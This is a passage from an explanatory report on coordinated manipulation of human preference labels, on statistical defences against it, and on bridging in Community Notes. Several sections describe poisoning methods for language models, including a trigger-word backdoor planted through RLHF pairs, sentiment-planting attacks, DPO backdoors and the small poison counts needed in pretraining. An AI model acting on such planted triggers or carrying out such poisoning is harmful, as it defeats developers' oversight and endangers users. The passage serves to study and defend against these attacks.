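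All of these limits assume that adversaries can send any gradient. A labeler can usually choose only a label, which restricts the harm. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that in this case the unavoidable squared error is of order

δ² · min(A², ξ²),

where δ is the share of poisoned participants, A is the furthest that false labels can push a gradient from the honest mean, and ξ is the furthest that any honest participant lies from it. While ξ is smaller than A, more disagreement means more unavoidable error. Once ξ exceeds A, further disagreement adds nothing. The claim that doubling the disagreement doubles the damage therefore holds only up to a point when attackers control nothing but labels.

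Peng and colleagues also found that filters can make results worse. They trained image classifiers with ten participants, one of whom had false labels. When they divided the data randomly, the filters did better than a plain average in the simplest test. But when each participant held only one class of image, the plain average did best, because the filters had trouble separating false labels from unusual but honest data.

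### What the size of the model adds

Small errors can add up in large models because they have many parameters. If an attacker shifts each of d components by the same small amount, the total distance is √d times that amount. In the comparison in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023), the worst-case error of simple rules such as the median grows in proportion to √(αd). Stronger methods reduce this to √α, with no dependence on d. However, the computation they need grows so steeply with d that practical versions for large models lose the guarantee.

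Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied linear and logistic regression protected by two well-known defences. With H honest data points and P false ones, an attacker can make training stop at any model the attacker chooses once the number of parameters D reaches about

169 · (H/P)².

With 100 honest points for each false one, that is 1.7 million parameters, far fewer than a modern reward model has. The proof assumes that honest inputs point in random directions. In a space with many dimensions, each honest example then gives little information about which way the model should move, while an attacker can point every false example in the same direction.

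Hoang's result seems relevant to reward models, because the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression. But the attacker in the proof writes the inputs as well as the labels. Hoang's reasoning suggests that an attacker who can only change labels, such as an annotator judging pairs supplied by the developer, does about √D times less harm. Chatbot users who write their own prompts have more control than these annotators, but they don't write the responses.

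### Estimating each labeler's reliability

A developer who has many labels from each person can look for people who are often wrong. The standard tool is a model Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has a correct label and every labeler has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that person is to give each answer for each correct label. The developer can't observe either, so an algorithm estimates them in turn. It starts with the majority's labels, calculates how often each labeler matches them, recomputes the labels with more weight on reliable people, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

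When two labels are equally likely, a labeler who is right with probability a receives a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). The weight is 2.2 for a labeler who is right 90% of the time, 0 for one who guesses, and −2.2 for one who is right 10% of the time. A saboteur who nearly always picks the worse response helps the developer, because the negative weight reverses the vote.

Such models have performed well in tests, even with many adversaries. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) simulated annotators scoring AI systems, with up to 40% of the annotators adversarial. The mean squared error of the systems' scores rose from 0.0020 to 0.0084 under majority vote, but only from 0.0014 to 0.0035 under Dawid–Skene. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error with 40% adversaries was about 0.09 for majority vote and 0.06 for Dawid–Skene. Even majority vote ranked the systems with 98.8% accuracy,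 because each score was an average over many items.

An earlier simulation, *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), started with 40 ordinary workers and five experts, then added as many as 40 adversaries. Two methods that estimate reliability statistically kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, though their results became more erratic from run to run. A weighted majority vote lost accuracy quickly, and with around 30% adversaries it did worse than an unweighted vote.

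Adversaries are harder to detect if their errors resemble honest ones. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, simulated this with neural networks that labeled images of digits. Honest labelers gave their best guess, and adversaries gave their second-best guess, which is the wrong answer an honest labeler would be most likely to give. Three leading methods for learning from noisy labels failed as the number of false labels grew. All three pooled the labels without recording who supplied them.

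Dawson and Polikar's own method trained a separate model of each labeler, predicted how that labeler would have labeled every other image, and then combined the predictions. In one test, nine honest labelers supplied 1,000 labels each and a single adversary supplied up to 49,000. The method remained accurate even when the adversary, one of ten labelers, had supplied 84% of the labels. It also withstood several adversaries, but failed when they became very numerous. Predicting the missing labels matters for preference data because datasets with one annotator per prompt have no overlapping judgments to compare.

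These successes depend on two conditions that may not hold against a lobby. Digits and the items in the simulation by Bonagiri and colleagues have correct answers, but a choice between a religious and a secular reply may not. The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that labelers err independently once the correct label is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that colluding annotators can be especially harmful to methods that rely on this assumption. None of the adversaries in these simulations followed a common plan to promote a particular view.

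However, collusion can leave traces in how often labelers agree. If two labelers are each right 80% of the time on a balanced two-way question and err independently, they will agree 68% of the time. If they agree 95% of the time, their errors are not independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) used such patterns of joint responses to find adversaries who may cooperate, and showed the method's promise on synthetic and real data. But unusual agreement doesn't prove collusion, because members of one congregation who honestly prefer religious replies would also agree far more often than independent errors could explain.

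### What filtering costs honest minorities

Removing everyone with an unusual opinion can distort the data more than the manipulators do. Suppose 950 of 1,000 labelers are honest, and 100 of those prefer the religious reply. The other 50 labelers are a coordinated group who also vote for it. The share among honest labelers is 10.5%. Without a filter, the developer would measure 15%, which is 4.5 percentage points too high. A filter that removed everyone who chose the religious reply would reduce the measured share to zero, which is 10.5 points too low, and two-thirds of the people it removed would be honest.

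In general, if q is the honest minority's share of honest labelers, doing nothing produces an error of α(1 − q) and removing all dissenters produces an error of q. Removing them is the better choice only if

q < α/(1 + α).

The filter therefore helps only when the honest minority is smaller than the coordinated group. Developers gain less from filtering on opinion as sincere dissent increases.

Real filters are less crude, but they can make the same mistake. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods for discounting annotators who submit careless or meaningless answers. Most of these spammers' labels were distributed much like those of good annotators. The methods could reliably identify only a minority of spammers, who tended to follow a fixed pattern, and could instead remove sincere annotators with minority opinions. Filtering can also change results when nobody is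 cheating, as it did for some harmfulness verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues examined.

Part of the problem is that standard reliability models assume each item has a single correct label. A minority annotator who answers sincerely will repeatedly miss that label, so the model will give them a low reliability score, as it would a careless annotator. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead estimates separate correct labels for different subpopulations. In tests where each annotator's true competence was known, its competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values and were about equally accurate for majority and minority annotators.

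NUTMEG needs enough minority annotators on each item to separate a shared view from spam, and some items may have too few. It also does not settle how to handle a coordinated group. If the members answer consistently, the group could look like a competent subpopulation with its own opinion, just as a sincere minority does.

### Signs of coordination

The argument from two explanations assumes that the developer has only the ratings. The lower bound that Peng and colleagues proved similarly assumes that the algorithm must give the same result no matter which participants are poisoned. Any evidence about who is working together can favor one explanation over the other.

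Evidence that separates manipulators from honest dissenters often comes from their behavior rather than their opinions. For example, many accounts may have been created on the same day, several may share a device or payment method, or a batch of labels may arrive faster than anyone could read the responses. *Balancing Quality and Variation* mentions time spent on a task as one alternative to judging annotators by their labels. Honest labelers with minority views have no particular reason to fail these checks.

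Even an imperfect signal could help a great deal. In the example with 1,000 labelers, suppose a check flags 80% of the coordinated group and 2% of honest people, whatever their views. Removing the flagged accounts would eliminate 40 of the 50 coordinated labelers but only two of the 100 sincere dissenters, along with 17 of the other 850. The measured share for the religious reply would be 11.5%, about one point above the true figure. These rates are invented, and a real check might do much worse, particularly if honest people share devices at home or at work.

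Collecting repeated answers from the same person also helps. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017), Qiao and Valiant posed a problem in which each person supplies a batch of answers, some people are adversarial, and honest people may differ by a limited amount. Chen, Li and Moitra explain in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) that if each person gives only one answer, an error proportional to the adversaries' share is unavoidable. A developer can do better with many answers per person. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) notes that keeping each person's answers together makes much finer distinctions possible.

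Suppose every honest person labels 100 comparable pairs of replies and has a 50% chance of choosing the religious reply in each. Almost all of them would choose it between 35% and 65% of the time. If 5% of labelers were manipulators who always chose the religious reply, they would raise its overall share by 2.5 percentage points, but their 100% rate would make them easy to identify. If the developer excluded everyone outside the normal range, manipulators would have to choose the religious reply no more than 65% of the time to remain, and could then raise its share by at most about 0.75 points.

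The advantage shrinks when honest people firmly disagree. If some of them sincerely choose religious replies 90% of the time, the developer must either accept rates that high or exclude those people. Longer records remove the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty due to real disagreement, as in the analysis by Ruan and colleagues.

Comparing labelers' judgments with one another can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Suppose two labelers judge the same 200 pairs and each disagrees with the majority on 20 of them. If they disagreed independently, about two of those pairs would be the same. If 18 are the same, a shared outlook or a common plan is far more likely than chance. A sudden change would point more strongly to a plan, for example if dozens of people with different histories began to favor the same kind of reply in the same week. Even then, the developer would have to rule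 out a news event or a change in the instructions.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying the people who provide data, ideally with one verifiable identity per person. This would stop one person from posing as hundreds, but hundreds of real people could still coordinate. Detection also depends on how the developer collects feedback. The 20 or so crowdworkers who produced most of Anthropic's 2022 data each left a long record, while a chatbot user who presses thumbs-down twice a year leaves almost none.

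## When disagreement makes little difference: subjects few honest labelers rated

A coordinated group needs many labels only when honest labelers have rated the same subject. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 honest preference pairs, none of which mentions a certain small drug company. A group adds 20 pairs and labels the response that praises the company as better in each. Those 20 labels make up about 0.2% of the dataset but are the only ones about the company. It hardly matters whether the honest labelers agree 95% or 55% of the time about everything else. This is the strongest case for treating disagreement as a minor factor.

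### Behavior that depends on a rare trigger

A backdoor is an extreme version of the same idea. It is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, usually a word or string that almost never occurs in ordinary text. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and pairs it with the behavior they want, such as obeying a dangerous request. Researchers use the term "poisoning" for this kind of tampering with training data.

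None of the honest examples contains the trigger, so they don't contradict the new association. A model can therefore fit both sets of examples, refusing dangerous requests in general but obeying them when the trigger appears. Tests on prompts without the trigger won't reveal this behavior.

A secret trigger affects only people who type it, so a criminal could use one to get forbidden instructions, but a religious lobby could not use one to change what grieving users read. To influence ordinary users, a group needs a subject, such as the drug company, that is rare in the training data but still comes up in conversation.

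### Poisoning preference data with a trigger

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a dishonest annotator could plant a backdoor through RLHF. Their imagined annotator writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds the word "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful response as better. To simulate this, they took Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data, added the word to a random selection of prompts, and swapped the labels on those pairs. They trained reward models of two sizes and measured how often each gave the higher score to the response the original labeler had preferred. The table shows the results for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model.

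| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the data, the trigger already made the model favor the harmful response more than half the time. At 10%, the model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger was about what one would expect if the trigger reversed every judgment. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a routine test would have missed the attack.

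Rando and Tramèr compared poisoning random pairs with poisoning only the pairs whose two responses a clean reward model scored furthest apart. Honest labelers would probably have found these pairs the easiest to judge. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, accuracy on triggered prompts fell to 49.1% for the selected pairs and 42.5% for random pairs. With 3% poisoned, it fell to 29.0% and 38.2%, so neither method was consistently better. If an attacker gained much from contested pairs, random selection should have done better, because it included them. However, the score difference is only a rough stand-in for agreement, because this dataset has just one label per pair.

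The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots with reinforcement learning, which still uses the attacker's prompts but no longer uses human labels. They then compared the chatbots' answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared only when they poisoned about 5% of the pairs. An attack that poisoned only prompts about murder succeeded at 3% but did not spread far to other subjects. For all these attacks, they assumed that the developer used the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot, and never checked the labels.

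Rando and Tramèr suggest that disagreement may have made the chatbot harder to poison. RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels because annotators agree so little, and they think this tolerance might also weaken poisoning. They did not test this, and their results give some reason to doubt it, because the reward model learns directly from the noisy labels and was the part that failed at 0.5% poisoning.

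### Poisoning without a secret word

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, studied an attacker who wants a chatbot to mention a chosen subject in answers to ordinary prompts, always favorably or always unfavorably. The subjects included Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The researchers used a language model to write replies that closely resembled good honest ones but mentioned the subject. Most of the poisoned pairs ranked such a reply above one that honest people had rejected. The rest trained the reward model to give lower scores to replies that mentioned the subject with the sentiment the attacker did not want.

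They added 3,500 of these pairs to about 349,000 pairs derived from Reddit votes (1% of the original dataset) and 2,000 to about 44,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). A reward model trained on the original Anthropic data scored the planted reply higher than the honest labelers' favorite 22% of the time on average, compared with 88% after poisoning. The honest labels had therefore counted somewhat against these replies, perhaps because the replies strayed from the question, but 2,000 planted pairs were enough to overcome this.

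The chatbot then went through three rounds of training. In each round, it wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the chatbot trained on those. The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations of subject, sentiment and dataset, meaning that the planted mentions became more frequent from round to round and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers.

Favorable mentions were the easiest to plant. They appeared in at least 95% of answers for all six subjects on Anthropic's data and four of the six on Reddit's. A developer would surely notice a chatbot that praised an oil company in nearly every reply, so a real attacker would have to show more restraint. Unfavorable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in no more than about 3% of answers.

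The attack also relied on poisoning two stages of training. Baumgärtner and colleagues put the planted replies into both the examples that the chatbot first learned to imitate and the reward model's data. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned chatbot's answers, it seldom chose the planted ones unless they were already in the majority. The researchers therefore recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

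### Later attacks on preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. This may remove some of the protection that Rando and Tramèr observed. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, a tenth of the share that Rando and Tramèr needed, was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO.

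*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a less successful attack that used more poisoned data. The attack used DPO, with 10% of the pairs poisoned, to try to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned the poisoned preference on the training pairs, but it carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

Honest preference data can also weaken a backdoor planted earlier. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr with newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The experimenters planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the examples in the supervised stage, where a model learns to imitate good answers, and then applied DPO. The backdoor stopped working when the preference data were clean. Honest labels may therefore protect somewhat against a backdoor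 even when they have nothing to do with its trigger.

*GREAT* (2025) proposes backdoors for RLHF that respond to natural, emotional prompts instead of a fixed string, and tests them on triggers that were not in the poisoned data. Models can also generalize from a fixed trigger. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), models in the PoisonBench benchmark often responded to variations of a trigger that they had never seen in training. Users can set off a natural trigger without knowing about it, but honest labelers are also more likely to have rated prompts of that kind, so the attacker may have more honest ratings to outweigh.

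### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Although honest votes on a pair cancel a coordinated group's votes on it, honest examples without the trigger may do nothing to counter the poisoned ones. In that case, the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the data, and collecting more honest data would give little protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave larger models more text, as developers usually do. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest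 models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. In a separate pretraining test, further training on clean text slowly weakened an existing backdoor.

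Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion about preference data, on weaker evidence. When they poisoned 3% of the pairs and ran two passes of reinforcement learning over the prompts, the chatbot encountered poisoned prompts about 2,550 times. When they poisoned 5% and ran one pass, it encountered them about 2,100 times, yet the backdoor was stronger. They inferred that the share of poisoned data matters more than the absolute amount. But a model may learn less from seeing the same prompt twice than from seeing two different ones, and they never varied the amount of clean data.

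*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data can matter. The experiments fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that led them to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behavior peaked at a rate between 42% and 62% in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500, adding clean examples reduced the rate, as the average batch (the set of examples used in each training step) came to hold fewer than one poisoned example. With 400 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, the behavior disappeared.

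Clean data sometimes helped the attacker. One model never showed the behavior after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, so in that case the attack needed clean examples to work.

Neither Souly and colleagues nor *Homeopathic Learning* tested preference pairs. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,100 pairs. In a dataset of ten million pairs, the same 2,100 (0.02% of the total) might be enough if the attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs, but the attacker would need 500,000 if it depends on their share.

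### A theorem that combines rarity and disagreement

Research on algorithmic collective action offers a way to compare the effects of rarity and disagreement. This research covers people who coordinate changes to their own data to influence a company's model, such as freelancers who edit their resumes so that a platform will recommend them. These groups often have sympathetic aims, but the same mathematics applies to any coordinated group.

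Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, consider a company that trains a classifier, which assigns a label to each input. A group makes up a share α of the people who supply data. Its members alter their inputs in an agreed way, for example by adding an unusual symbol, and attach a target label to them. The group's success S is the probability that the trained classifier gives the target label to an input altered in this way. They proved that

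S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε).

- Δ measures how far the honest data favor another label. On each targeted input, it compares the share of honest data with the most common label to the share with the target label. Δ is the largest such gap.
- ξ is the share of honest data that falls on the targeted inputs. It is close to zero for a secret trigger.
- ε measures the learner's imperfection. A classifier with ε = 0 always chooses the most common label in the data for each input. Otherwise, it makes the best choices for some distribution that differs from the real one by at most ε.

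For a perfect learner, the proof only requires counting votes on each input. Suppose a targeted input accounts for a share u of the honest data and a share v of the group's data. The honest lead against the target label is at most (1 − α)Δu, so the group wins whenever αv is larger. On any input where the group loses, v is at most ((1 − α)/α)Δu. Across all targeted inputs, the values of u add up to at most ξ, so the inputs where the group loses make up at most ((1 − α)/α)Δξ of its data.

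The flip threshold is the special case in which the whole dataset consists of votes on one preference pair. Then ξ is 1, Δ is the gap between the honest vote shares, and the vote count gives the same threshold as before.

In the case of the grieving user, a group needed 77 votes, 45% of all votes on that prompt, to overturn an 85-to-9 majority. But if the dataset also contained 9,306 honest labels on other prompts, the group's 77 labels would make up only 0.8% of the total.

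A subject's rarity helps the group only if the group can choose what it labels. If the developer assigned pairs at random, the group would supply roughly the same share of labels on every pair, whatever its subject. Rando and Tramèr's imagined annotator had this choice because they wrote the prompts, as chatbot users do.

### How much disagreement changes the required size

Solving the inequality for α gives a group size that guarantees any chosen level of success. For 90% success against a perfect learner, it is

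α = Δξ/(0.1 + Δξ).

| Share of honest data on the targeted inputs (ξ) | Sufficient group if honest data strongly favor another label (Δ = 0.9) | Sufficient group if honest data are closely split (Δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.89% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

On fairly common inputs, coordinated manipulators need almost a third of the population if honest labelers agree, but about 5% if they disagree. On very rare inputs, less than 0.1% is enough in either case.

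Disagreement still matters in relative terms, because Δ and ξ multiply each other. When the targeted inputs are rare, cutting Δ from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the sufficient group about ninefold. With a million labelers and ξ at 0.01%, the group falls from about 900 people to about 100. That difference might matter to a group of volunteers but may not matter to a company that can pay 900 people.

These sizes are sufficient but not necessary, so a developer can't conclude from the table that a smaller group would be harmless. Suppose Δ is 0.9 and the group puts all its data on a single input that makes up 5% of the honest data. Counting votes directly shows that the group wins with just over 4.3% of the population, although the theorem guarantees 90% success only at 31%. The theorem's threshold is higher because it also covers groups that spread their data badly over many inputs.

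The guarantee also weakens quickly if the learner is imperfect. With ε at 5%, the sufficient group in the table's hardest case rises from 31% to 49%. Once ε reaches about 9%, the theorem doesn't guarantee 90% success to any group, however large. Nobody knows the right ε for a reward model, which must score prompts and responses that weren't in its training data.

### The resume experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their predictions on 29,783 resumes from a freelancing platform, in more than 2,000 training runs. A small language model learned to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. The group's members inserted a rarely used dash-like symbol after every 20 words in their resumes and changed their own skill labels to the target skill. The experimenters then added the symbol to every test resume and counted how often the model predicted that skill.

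The attack worked consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 resumes. The spacing of the symbol made little difference, as the theorem predicts, because the symbol was unusual wherever it appeared. Training the model longer made the attack more successful, which also fits the theorem if longer training reduces ε.

Members often can't change their labels, so Hardt and colleagues also tested a strategy that changed only the text. Only people who already had the target skill inserted the symbol in their resumes. The model learned to include the target among its predicted skills once about 10% of the people with that skill took part, which was between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. But the strategy did not reliably make the target the model's top prediction.

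Their theory suggested that honest agreement was the obstacle. Let r be the lowest probability, over all inputs, that the honest data give the target label. For a perfect learner, the size that guarantees the text-only strategy a success rate of S is

α = ((1 − r)/r) · ξ/(1 − S).

With ξ at 0.01% and S at 90%, the sufficient group is 9.9% of the population if r is 1%, but 0.9% if r is 10%. If r is zero, the theorem gives no guarantee.

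To test this explanation, they replaced some training labels with random ones. Even a small fraction of random labels greatly increased how often the text-only strategy controlled the top prediction. In this case, weaker agreement in the rest of the data clearly helped a coordinated group.

A lobby could use a similar strategy without lying. Its members might add a certain phrase to their prompts only when they expected to prefer the religious reply, and then vote sincerely. The phrase would then appear in the training data mostly alongside votes for religious replies. If nobody preferred religious replies, the lobby would have no sincere votes to mark with the phrase.

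However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about honest disagreement. Random labels give every skill a little support on every resume, while people with conflicting values disagree in a pattern, usually over particular options on particular subjects. If honest people split evenly between two labels and the group wants a third, Δ falls only from 1 to 0.5 and r stays at zero, so the text-only strategy would gain nothing from the split. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so any disagreement there does give the group's choice some support. But a reward model might learn which subjects divide people, which it could not do with random noise. Hardt and colleagues did not test patterned disagreement.

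### Poor coordination

The theorem assumes that every member of the group follows the plan exactly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the resume experiment with members who made mistakes, such as using the wrong symbol or putting the right one in the wrong places. When the mistakes affected both the text and the label, the success of a group of 0.5% fell from nearly 100% to under 60% as more of its members made mistakes.

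A group making up 0.25% of the data, in which 10% of members made mistakes, outperformed one making up 0.5%, in which 40% did. The smaller group did better even though its correct members made up only about 0.23% of the data, compared with 0.30% for the larger group. The mistakes must therefore have done some harm beyond reducing the number of correct members.

Groups of 0.5% or more lost little of their effect when members got only the text wrong and still used the target label. At least for this model, using the wrong symbol was worse than putting the right symbol in the wrong place.

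These results suggest that secret triggers have a practical drawback. Every member must know the exact trigger, and any of them could reveal it. A lobby told only to choose the religious reply has far fewer ways to make a mistake, but it has to work on prompts that honest people also rate.

### Rival groups

Honest labelers may ignore a subject that several organized groups care about. For instance, an oil company's supporters and an environmental campaign might both label responses about the company. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases by adding a penalty for competition. With a perfect learner and two groups that want different labels, the penalty for one group is at most the share of its rival's data that falls on the group's targeted inputs, multiplied by the rival's size relative to the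 group's. If the two groups are equally large and that share is 5%, the group's guaranteed success drops by five percentage points, and if the share is 100%, the guarantee disappears.

A later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), showed how the outcome depends on what the groups want. Suppose five groups each supply 1% of the data. If they attach the same label to the same inputs, they have the strength of a single group supplying 5%. If they target different inputs, each has only the strength of its own 1%. If they attach different labels to the same inputs, they eliminate one another's guarantees of success.

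They also calculated guarantees for four groups that together supplied 40% of the data and targeted the same inputs. The average guaranteed success was 0.97 when groups of similar size wanted the same label and close to zero when they wanted different labels. They tested the guarantees by training two kinds of classifier on synthetic and US Census data. One kind met its guarantee in all 60 tests, and the other, a simpler linear model, did so in 58.

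Conflict between organized groups can therefore protect a model on a subject that honest labelers have ignored. This protection is unreliable because it requires an opponent of similar size that targets the same inputs. An opposing campaign is unlikely to know about a secret trigger, and an obscure drug company may have no organized critics.

Battiloro and colleagues also point out that planting a new association is easier than removing an existing one. Rare inputs have few honest labels, so there is almost nothing to counteract a new association, but a group that wants to remove one must overcome all the honest data that support it. For example, an attacker who wanted a chatbot to obey dangerous requests from everyone, with no trigger, would have to overcome all the honest labels that favor refusing.

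## Whether disagreement can protect: requiring approval from opposed groups

In an ordinary vote, a group gains influence with every supporter it recruits. If approval must instead come from people who usually disagree, a camp that votes together can meet only its own half of the requirement, however many members it has. Supporters of this approach see honest disagreement as a safeguard because it shows which people's approval is independent.

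Researchers call this approach bridging. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a fact-checking program on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different outlooks find it helpful. The ratings are used to select notes, not to train an AI system, but X publishes the program's code and data, so researchers can test how well bridging withstands manipulation by organised groups.

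### The case for bridging

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favorable, and outside researchers warned that coordinated users could abuse this rule. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the bridging rule that the designers chose instead. The designers also worried that a large group of honest raters might approve a misleading note because it fitted their beliefs.

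The designers compared the two rules in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Democrats found the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten. Bridging therefore chose better notes from ordinary ratings, but the survey did not test whether it resists manipulation.

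Fake accounts can easily produce many favorable votes, but bridging also requires agreement between people with opposing views, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at X and Stanford University point out in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). To fake that agreement, an attacker has to understand how different kinds of users rate. Goyal, Arora and Goel likewise argue in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) that the design makes it difficult for any one partisan group to control which notes appear.

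Bridging cannot work unless raters sometimes disagree, because otherwise the algorithm has no opposing sides to bridge. Meta has built its own version of Community Notes from X's code. In 2025 it asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content policies, how to decide which countries to leave out. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) lists several possible factors, including the ability "to achieve disagreement required for consensus".

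### How the algorithm scores a note

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It models each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

- The overall mean reflects how favorable ratings are in general.
- Leniency is how much more readily this rater approves notes than others do.
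- Helpfulness is the note's appeal after the model has accounted for everything else.
- The two biases are positions on a single scale. If rater and note are on the same side of zero, the product is positive and the predicted rating rises. If they are on opposite sides, it falls.

The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings alone, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. It minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty on helpfulness, leniency and the overall mean is five times as heavy as the penalty on bias, so the model attributes as much approval as it can to shared outlook before attributing it to a note's helpfulness.

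X's basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness exceeds 0.4 and the absolute value of its bias is below 0.5. The penalty also makes a note's score depend on how many ratings it has. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note with ten real ratings therefore gets only about half the score it would get from an unlimited number of similar ratings.

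### An example with two camps

Suppose raters in camp A have a bias of 0.8, raters in camp B have a bias of −0.8, and all have a leniency of zero. The overall mean is 0.17, as in X's data. With the raters' values fixed, scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through the two camps' average ratings. The note's helpfulness is the line's height at a rater bias of zero, minus the overall mean, and the note's bias is the line's slope.

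| Raters in A who approve | Raters in B who approve | Favorable ratings | Helpfulness | Bias | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.63 | No |
| 1,100 of 1,100 | 0 of 20 | 98% | 0.33 | 0.63 | No |
| 100 of 100 | 5 of 20 | 88% | 0.46 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 100 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 92% | 0.58 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 100 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 73% | 0.43 | 0.50 | No |

These figures leave out the penalties, which would lower helpfulness by up to about 0.06 but would not change any of the decisions.

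The first three rows show how bridging protects against a campaign that mobilizes only its own side. A thousand more supporters from camp A make no difference to a note that camp B rejects, but five approvals from camp B are enough to publish it.

Bridging makes it hard for one camp to promote a note alone, but it can make it easier for one camp to block a note that many people on both sides like. In the last two rows, half of camp B approves the note, and then 30 more members of that camp join and reject it. The note's bias reaches 0.50, so X would not publish it. Under simple majority voting, the objectors would have needed 101 extra votes to block it.

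### Members with no opinion

People with no view on a question can also limit a determined minority. Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues, in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (2011), simulated animals that had to choose a direction and move together. Six preferred one target and five preferred another. When the five held their preference strongly enough, they usually decided where the group went. Adding members with no preference returned control to the six, because the newcomers tended to follow their neighbors and so amplified even a slight numerical lead.

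The researchers then tested this with golden shiners, a schooling fish. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one, a color the species already favored. Without untrained fish, the five won most of the 18 trials. The six won more often when the group included five untrained fish, and more often still when it included ten.

The effect matters only if the minority feels more strongly than the majority, since otherwise the majority tends to win anyway. If the minority's preference is too strong, no number of uninformed members can overcome it. Beyond a certain number, extra uninformed members gradually weaken the effect by adding noise.

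Members must also respond to one another, which labelers who work alone cannot do. If ten undecided people joined the six and the five in a secret ballot and voted by coin toss, the six would win only 62% of the time instead of every time. Couzin and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to open discussion than to labels collected separately. In either setting, the opposition that bridging requires would have to come from people who have opinions.

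### A simulated attack on Community Notes

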